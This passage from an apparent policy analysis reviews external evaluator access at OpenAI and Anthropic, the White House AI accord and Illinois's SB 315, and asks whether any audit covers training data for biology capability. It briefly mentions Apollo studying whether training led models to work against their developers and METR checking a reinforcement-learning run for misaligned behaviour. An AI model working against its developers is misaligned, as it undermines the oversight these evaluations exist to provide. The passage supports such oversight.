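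OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company post saying that evaluators may receive checkpoints, source code and "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. A biology audit would need almost exactly this access, but the initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards. Thezvi argues that these short projects give evaluators much less access than employees have, partly because OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to.

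Apollo has the most explicit access to training data. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo's team will see relevant datasets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo will use this access to study whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misaligned behaviour, partly by sampling the model's attempts at training tasks. METR might come across any biology tasks in that run, but its assignment doesn't include counting them.

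Apollo's publication terms would also limit what a biology audit could report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Whether a dataset counts as targeted training can depend on why someone chose it, and employees may be the only source for that. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

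Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to lead another embedded evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic sells Claude to life-science companies, so its commercial partners may have an interest in how the public sees Claude's biology skills.

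### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits them to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as biosecurity during training. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company whose monitoring detected a jump in biology skill could pass this assessment without anyone explaining the jump. The accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

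Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement covers only frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Annual audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

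The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These could sometimes include training data. An auditor would have good reason to inspect the pretraining text if the developer's published safety framework promised to filter hazardous biology from it, but much less reason if the framework promised nothing about training data. A developer could therefore face a less thorough audit by promising less in its framework.

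| Arrangement | Access to training data | Attention to biology |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, through internal systems | Not a stated focus |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, where relevant to its assessment | None stated |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and training attempts from one run | None stated |
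| White House accord | Not mentioned | Companies monitor biosecurity capabilities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if reasonably necessary for the audit | Only through the developer's duties on catastrophic risk |

The evaluators who can see training data are not looking at biology. SecureBio is, but it has no announced access to that data. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. SecureBio already has suitable biology tests and results for earlier models, so it could begin an audit if Anthropic gave it a data manifest, a list of reinforcement-learning tasks and stored checkpoints of two successive models.
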